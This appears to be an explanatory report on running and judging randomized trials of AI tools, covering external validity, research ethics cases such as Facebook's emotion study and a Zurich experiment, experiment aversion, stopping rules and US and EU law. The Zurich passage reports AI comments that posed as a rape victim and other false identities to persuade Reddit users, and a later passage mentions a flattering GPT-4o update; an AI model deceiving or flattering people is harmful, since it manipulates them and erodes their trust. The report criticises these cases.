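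A^(1 − 1/η)

With η = 0.8, earnings are multiplied by 1.5^(−0.25), or about 0.90, which gives the $900 in the table. With η = 2, they are multiplied by 1.5^0.5, or about 1.22, and translators earn $1,225. The same trial result could therefore mean a pay cut or a pay rise, depending on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper.

This approach is inexpensive, but its conclusion depends on extra assumptions that the lottery provides no evidence for. An estimate of η from past price changes may not hold when the price falls by 40 percent. Translators may also leave the profession, which would raise pay for the rest.

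Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI will raise productivity across the whole economy. It multiplies the average cost saving per task, estimated from early trials at about 15 percent, by the share of the economy's tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6 percent. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. If the share of tasks were 20 percent, the gain would be about 3 percent. The 4.6 percent figure comes from a time when AI could not work alone for long, so it is probably too low for the agents of late 2026.

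### Would the result hold somewhere else?

A trial's result can be correct for its participants but not for other people, which is why Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* that people often trust trials too much. A lottery makes the comparison among participants fair, but it doesn't show why the tool worked or whether the conditions that made it work exist elsewhere. The maths classes in Sierra Leone improved with Gemini when teachers planned lessons around it and a monitor kept the tablets charged. A school without those things can't count on the same result.

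One remedy is to estimate the effect for each group of workers and weight it by that group's share of the staff. The support assistant produced a gain of about 30 percent for novices and none for experienced agents. If those effects carried over, a firm where 60 percent of agents were novices could expect a gain of about 18 percent, and one where 20 percent were novices about 6 percent. This still assumes that the assistant helps novices equally in both firms, which could easily be wrong if the second firm has no record of its best agents' chats for the assistant to learn from.

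Defenders of trials reply that researchers can repeat them in different places, and that if a tool helps in ten quite different firms, it will probably help in an eleventh. Deaton and Cartwright answer with a story from the philosopher Bertrand Russell about a chicken that learns to expect food whenever the farmer comes, and is right every day until the farmer wrings its neck. Repeated trials can't show what will happen under conditions that none of them included.

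Trials can test explanations as well as results. If the support assistant works by passing on what the best agents know, new agents should gain most, experts should gain little, and agents should keep some of their gains when the tool is down. The software company's data fit all three predictions. The explanation also suggests that gains will be smaller in some jobs, for example those in which even the best people have no reliable method to pass on. An explanation that has passed several such tests is a better guide to what will happen at a new firm than the average effect measured at an earlier one.

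Equilibrium effects are hard to test this way because most trials give AI to too few people to change market prices. Ten trials that each gave AI to a few hundred translators would all show similar increases in earnings, because a page still cost $10 during all ten. To learn how far the price will fall, researchers have to observe at least one market where most translators have AI and another where most do not.

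## When is it acceptable to experiment on users, workers and students?

Randomized rollouts make some people wait for a tool, and withdrawal tests make others give one up. Many of these people never agreed to take part. A rollout is easiest to defend when the organization could reasonably have given either option to everyone, when experts disagree about which is better, and when nobody loses much during the test. It is hardest to defend when people can't refuse, or when researchers do something to them that would be wrong even without random assignment. The law requires consent for only a small part of this testing, so companies mostly decide for themselves.

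### Consent, risk, fairness and uncertainty

In the Tuskegee study, which ended in 1972, US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them. A government commission responded to the scandal in 1979 with the Belmont Report, which still shapes research ethics. Under its principles, researchers should get informed consent, keep risks reasonable in relation to the benefits, and choose participants fairly.

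Consent counts only if people understand what will happen and can refuse without being punished. It is unfair to test on people just because they are easy to reach, such as low-paid staff or students in remedial classes, if others will get most of the benefit. Assigning participants to groups at random treats them fairly, but it doesn't ensure that they were selected fairly.

Medicine adds a condition called equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials*, a survey of clinicians in Pakistan, treats it as uncertainty among experts as a group. A doctor may prefer one treatment and still enrol patients in a trial, as long as her colleagues are divided. People who run AI trials often expect the tool to work, but they may be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial were confident that AI sped them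 up, when it had slowed them down.

### Facebook's experiment with emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, to test whether emotions spread between people online (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For some users, it left out a share of the posts with positive words, and for others a share of those with negative words. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. People could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

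The share of positive words in users' posts fell by 0.1 percentage points when they saw fewer positive posts. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so this is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Removing negative posts had a similarly small effect in the other direction.

Nobody asked the users whether they wanted to take part. The paper says their agreement to Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. No outside ethics board reviewed the experiment before it ran. Two of the three researchers were at Cornell University. According to the university's statement in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, its board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's professor had seen only the results. But the paper lists all three researchers as designers of the study. The editor who handled the paper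 told Retraction Watch that the researchers' letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset".

According to *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics of Facebook's emotional contagion study objected mainly to the lack of real consent and of meaningful outside review. The journal kept the paper but published a warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Scholars still disagree about whether the study was acceptable, as *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* describes.

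The tiny average effect supports the defence that the experiment did little harm, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. Each condition had about 155,000 people who posted during the week. If seeing fewer happy posts had badly affected one in 10,000 of them, that would be about 15 people, and counting positive words would not have identified them. Anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, and the paper doesn't mention excluding teenagers or people with depression. Facebook could at least have told people afterwards and let them remove their data.

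### AI comments on Reddit

In the months before March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they posted more than 1,700 comments and that the forum had 3.8 million members.

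The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), published a detailed account. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views of the person who had started the discussion, so that the AI could tailor its argument. The researchers read every comment before posting it. According to iAfrica, they falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. According to the draft results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human comments, measured by how often posters marked their view as changed.

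Unlike Facebook's study, this one had approval from a university ethics committee. But the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalized arguments without asking it again. They told the moderators only afterwards. They defended the study by saying that the question mattered to society, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the work could help forums protect users from malicious uses of AI.

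The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also reports. An offline test can't show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed it. However, the researchers could have recruited volunteers who knew that some of the arguments they read would come from AI, but not which ones.

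The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It said it had no power to stop publication and at first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal. Reddit announced formal legal demands, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Shortly before the scandal, *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* had recommended a similar approach, noting that researchers may have a committee's approval and still fail to protect users' rights.

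### Is giving a tool to everyone also an experiment?

People object to tests like Facebook's, but few complain about the changes Facebook makes to its site every day. *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that each change is also a test, but without a comparison group. Users don't consent to the changes either, and the company learns less from them. If the Turkish school had given GPT Base to every student, practice scores would have risen, and nobody could have shown that the tool was hurting exam results.

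*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the publisher Pearson randomly assigned schools to different versions of its teaching software, two of which showed students encouraging messages. Critics condemned the test, although probably no one would have objected if every student had seen the messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so adding the messages for everyone would have made the software worse.

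The argument can be made precise. Suppose a manager must choose between two versions of a tool and thinks her favourite has a probability p of being the better one. She can give it to everyone now, or spend T weeks testing both on half the staff each and then give everyone the winner. During the test, each person has a one-half chance of having the worse version, instead of 1 − p. After the test nobody has it, if the result is right. The test has paid for itself after another

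T × (p − ½) ÷ (1 − p) weeks

| Manager's confidence in her favourite (p) | Weeks for a four-week test to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 |
| 70 percent | 2.7 |
| 90 percent | 16 |
| 99 percent | 196 |

If a manager has no idea which of two versions of a tool is better, testing them leaves her staff no worse off on average. If she is almost certain, with good reason, the staff would wait nearly four years to benefit, and by then the tool would be obsolete. This calculation supports the principle of equipoise, which requires real uncertainty about which option is better before an experiment begins. It leaves out the cost of running the test and the possibility that the test picks the wrong version.

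In a talk, the bioethicist Meyer (2019) argues that organizations with captive audiences, such as employers, schools and governments, often have a duty to experiment. In *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, published in Nautilus, she adds that the alternative is to rely on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

### Do people dislike experiments, or the options in them?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to see whether the public accepts this argument. In one, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety steps. Participants rated how appropriate it was to print the steps on badges, to hang them on posters, or to assign patients at random to one or the other and compare the results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment. In the four studies whose comments the researchers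 analysed, 18 percent of those who rated an experiment complained that the people affected had not agreed or been told. Fewer than 1 percent of those who rated a single policy made that complaint, although those policies involved no consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed this reading. Each participant had rated only one option. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, a trial that serves one or the other is a problem for 60 percent, even if nobody minds trials. An experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least. When they estimated this for seven of the scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the least acceptable option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. In most of these scenarios, the share of people who objected to the experiment was slightly below the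 sum of the shares who objected to each policy. They also thought that the hospital story made the director look negligent, because only the experiment version showed that he knew of two life-saving reminders but gave each patient just one.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37 percent ranked the experiment best.

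Later studies also disagree. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found aversion in the one that repeated an original study exactly but not in the six that changed the wording, the answer options or the countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that these six changed too many things at once to tell which one mattered. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, by Vogt, Heck and colleagues, between 28 and 57 percent of American clinicians and laypeople, depending on the scenario, rated a trial below their least favourite of the options it tested. Average aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people did not think the experts already knew the answer.

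The evidence suggests that a sizeable minority dislikes experiments in themselves, and that honestly explaining what experts don't know might reduce objections. It doesn't show who is right. People who demand consent for a test but not for a new policy are inconsistent, but they could fix this by demanding more say over new policies.

### Where the argument is weaker

Comparing a test with a full release defends the test only if it would be acceptable to give either version to everyone. This defense works for two versions of Pearson's software but not for bots that pretend to be rape victims, because it would also be wrong to use those bots on every forum user. Facebook's case is somewhere in between, since the company has to choose which posts to show, but users would probably have objected if it had permanently hidden cheerful ones.

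Workers and students can't refuse to join an experiment as easily as a user who can close an app. An employee may worry that saying no will annoy her manager, and a student can hardly skip the maths lesson in which her class uses AI. An employer can reduce the pressure on staff by having outside researchers ask for consent and by never letting managers see who took part or how each person did. If a whole class gets an AI tool, families can at least refuse to let researchers use their child's data.

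Bystanders are harder to protect. Customers whose chats Taobao's AI handled rated the service lower, and patients in Penda's clinics bore the risk of bad advice. Asking every customer for consent is often impractical, but a company can still tell people that AI is involved, let them ask for a human, and count harm to them as an outcome of the trial.

Whether a test teaches more than a plain release also depends on what the company measures. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update measured users' approval, and the result encouraged a harmful launch. Users might fare better if, before a trial starts, someone who represents them could add to the outcomes it will measure.

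### Delay, withdrawal and suspected harm

When an organization can't supply everyone at once, a lottery is a fair way to choose who waits. The American software company had only two trainers, which limited how fast agents could get the assistant. Without such a limit, only uncertainty about the tool justifies the delay. If bonuses depend on output, people who wait may also lose money, so the employer should set separate targets for them. This matters far more for a holdout group that goes without the tool for two years than for the control group in a four-week trial.

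Taking a tool away from people who rely on it is harder to justify, since they will notice the loss. An employer can ask for volunteers, lower their targets for the duration, and choose by lottery which of them lose the tool. The people who depend on it most probably won't volunteer, so the results may understate dependence. The employer should exempt staff who use AI dictation or reading aids because of a disability, and should do so before the lottery so that the exemptions don't make the groups different.

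Researchers should not give people a product if they have good reason to think it will hurt them. But if people already use the product, researchers can randomize an attempt to make it safer. A company that suspects its companion chatbot makes people lonely could give a random half of its users a version that encourages them to take breaks, and let the other half keep the version they had chosen. If the first group becomes less lonely than the second, the original version was probably doing harm, and the experiment has made nobody worse off than before, unless the new version has problems of its own.

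### When should a trial stop early?

Researchers should decide before a trial what result would end it. If they check the data five times and stop at the first statistically significant difference, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, instead of the usual 5 percent. Checking a live dashboard every day raises that chance further. The standard remedy is to require much stronger evidence at early checks than at the end.

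Stopping an experiment for harm needs a different rule, because more people get hurt while waiting for strong evidence. Suppose a company gives a chatbot to one of two equally large groups and counts a rare harm, such as admission to hospital after a mental health crisis. If the chatbot makes no difference, each new case is equally likely to be in either group. The company could decide to stop if at least 15 of the first 20 cases are in the chatbot group.

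| True effect on the risk | Chance that the rule stops the trial |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Doubles it | 30% |
| Quadruples it | 80% |

This rule catches large dangers quickly and rarely gives a false alarm, but it would usually miss a doubling, so the trial needs further checks as cases accumulate. Medical trials often leave these checks to an independent committee that sees the results while the researchers do not. A company testing its own product has even more reason to use one, because its staff may not want to stop the trial.

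Stopping early because the tool seems to work has a cost of its own, since it ends the comparison before slower harms can appear.

### Children, and consent that changes behaviour

Children can't give legally valid consent, so researchers normally need a parent's permission and should also ask the child. Researchers in Google's Sierra Leone trial got consent from both. Many children already use chatbots at home, so excluding them from trials wouldn't protect them from the product. A supervised trial with a careful stopping rule may be safer than that unstudied use.

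Telling people about an experiment can also change the result. Workers who know that researchers are watching may try harder, and people who dislike the chance of being in the control group may refuse to take part, as METR found. One compromise is to tell people about the trial and its risks without saying which version they have. Another is to explain afterwards, which *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests when telling people beforehand would spoil the test. It also advises against using social media platforms for tests that might deceive people.

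A third approach randomizes people before asking for consent. Researchers ask only those offered the new treatment, while the others carry on as usual, having agreed only in general terms to the use of their records. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that most Americans consider this ethical, though respondents were less comfortable when the scenario was more emotional. The survey asked about a common food supplement, so people might be less comfortable with using this approach to test an AI therapist.

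### What American law requires

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities follow it for all their research with people. It usually requires informed consent and approval by an ethics board. A board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries minimal risk and could not practicably be done if consent were required. Vogt and colleagues report that boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials in everyday medical care.

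A private company that tests its own product with its own money is generally outside the Common Rule, although separate federal rules cover drugs and medical devices, and Maryland law extends the federal protections to all research with people. The Common Rule also covers only work meant to produce general knowledge. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify studies like the badge experiment as quality improvement, which requires neither consent nor review by an ethics board. Whether an experiment is regulated can therefore depend on its purpose, even if the risk to people is identical.

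University research can fall into this gap too. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports an experiment that used Meta's advertising system to test vaccination messages in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's ethics board accepted the lack of consent because Meta handled every interaction and the researchers saw only totals. Cornell's board had reasoned similarly about Facebook.

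### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for trying out AI on people before it goes on sale. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act, shows the text as amended in July 2026. Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions if they meet a list of requirements:

- The company sends a testing plan to the national regulator, and in countries that allow it, 30 days without an answer counts as approval.
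- The company registers the test, which may last six months, or twelve if it gives notice and explains why.
- Qualified staff oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard what the AI decides.
- The company protects people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- It reports serious incidents and suspends the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires people's informed consent before they take part in a real-world test. The company must tell them what the test is for, how long it lasts and how to have the AI's decision disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and can ask the company to delete their data. Police tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make them impossible, but they must not harm the people involved.

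The July 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) did not change the consent rules. It extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys, and added Article 60a, which lets countries allow similar tests of AI in cars, trains and aircraft.

Few of the trials described so far would fall under these rules, even if companies had run them in Europe before launch.

| Tool | Would Articles 60 and 61 apply before launch? |
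|---|---|
| AI job interviewer | Probably, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list |
| Tutor that assesses pupils and chooses their next lesson | Probably |
| Tutor that only gives hints | Probably not |
| Coding or office assistant | No, unless it also evaluates or monitors staff |
| Tool that checks doctors' decisions | Possibly, if it counts as a medical device |

Article 60 also stops applying once a product is on the market, so a company can then decide by lottery which customers get it. The article's time limit protects participants but rules out the multi-year tests that could reveal a loss of skill.

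Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's other main duties for recruitment and education systems, and the article that classifies these systems as high-risk, will not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far Article 60 binds anyone before then.

Data protection law covers many more experiments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as a record of each worker's output. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's requests, so employers usually have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, and tell staff what they collect. The rules are stricter for data on ethnicity and political opinions, which the Zurich researchers had a model guess. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, reported in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR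 was still going through the EU's legislative process.

Some countries also give staff a collective say. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' performance, which includes most AI tools that log how people use them. This partly makes up for the weakness of individual consent, because the council can refuse without any one employee taking the risk of doing so. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

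### Who sees the results?

People who bear the risk of an experiment can reasonably ask that others learn from it. But companies can choose not to publish their own trials, and if they publish only favorable results, tools look better than they are. Suppose a tool raises output by 1 percent and each trial has a standard error of 2 percentage points. A positive estimate is then statistically significant only if it is above 3.9 percent. If companies publish only significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect.

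Kohavi (2026) describes a published online experiment with 919 visits that had reported an effect of 55 percent. When Kohavi and others repeated it in three experiments with about 2 to 3 million users each, they estimated effects between 0.16 and 0.73 percent, none of which was statistically significant.

The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan, including the main outcome, before they see any data. This makes it harder to choose the most flattering result afterwards, and it leaves a record of the trial even if nobody reports the results. Company trials are often not preregistered. The public registry entry for the three company-run Copilot trials that Cui and colleagues analysed dates from October 2024, after the trials had ended. It lists no public data, and its fields for ethics approval are blank, though someone may still have reviewed the trials.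 The researchers did disclose Accenture's abandoned second experiment, which outsiders would otherwise probably never have heard of.

Trials of dangerous capabilities are even more secretive. Paskov and colleagues repeatedly asked people in the AI industry for interviews, but only one agreed. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of a biology trial could help an attacker, but regulators or vetted reviewers could read such reports privately. California and New York now require public reporting of safety evaluations, but these laws concern the most advanced models, not an employer's trial of an office assistant.

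European law gives outsiders only limited access to companies' test results and data. Companies that test under Article 60 of the AI Act must tell the regulator the final outcome, but they don't have to publish it, and their entries in the register of tests are public only if they agree. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. An AI service is covered only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these.

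Most academics therefore still need a company's permission. They can ask for terms that protect the result, such as the right to publish whatever they find, a plan registered before the experiment starts, and access to the raw data instead of a summary. A company that accepts these terms gives up control over unwelcome results, which makes favourable ones easier to believe.
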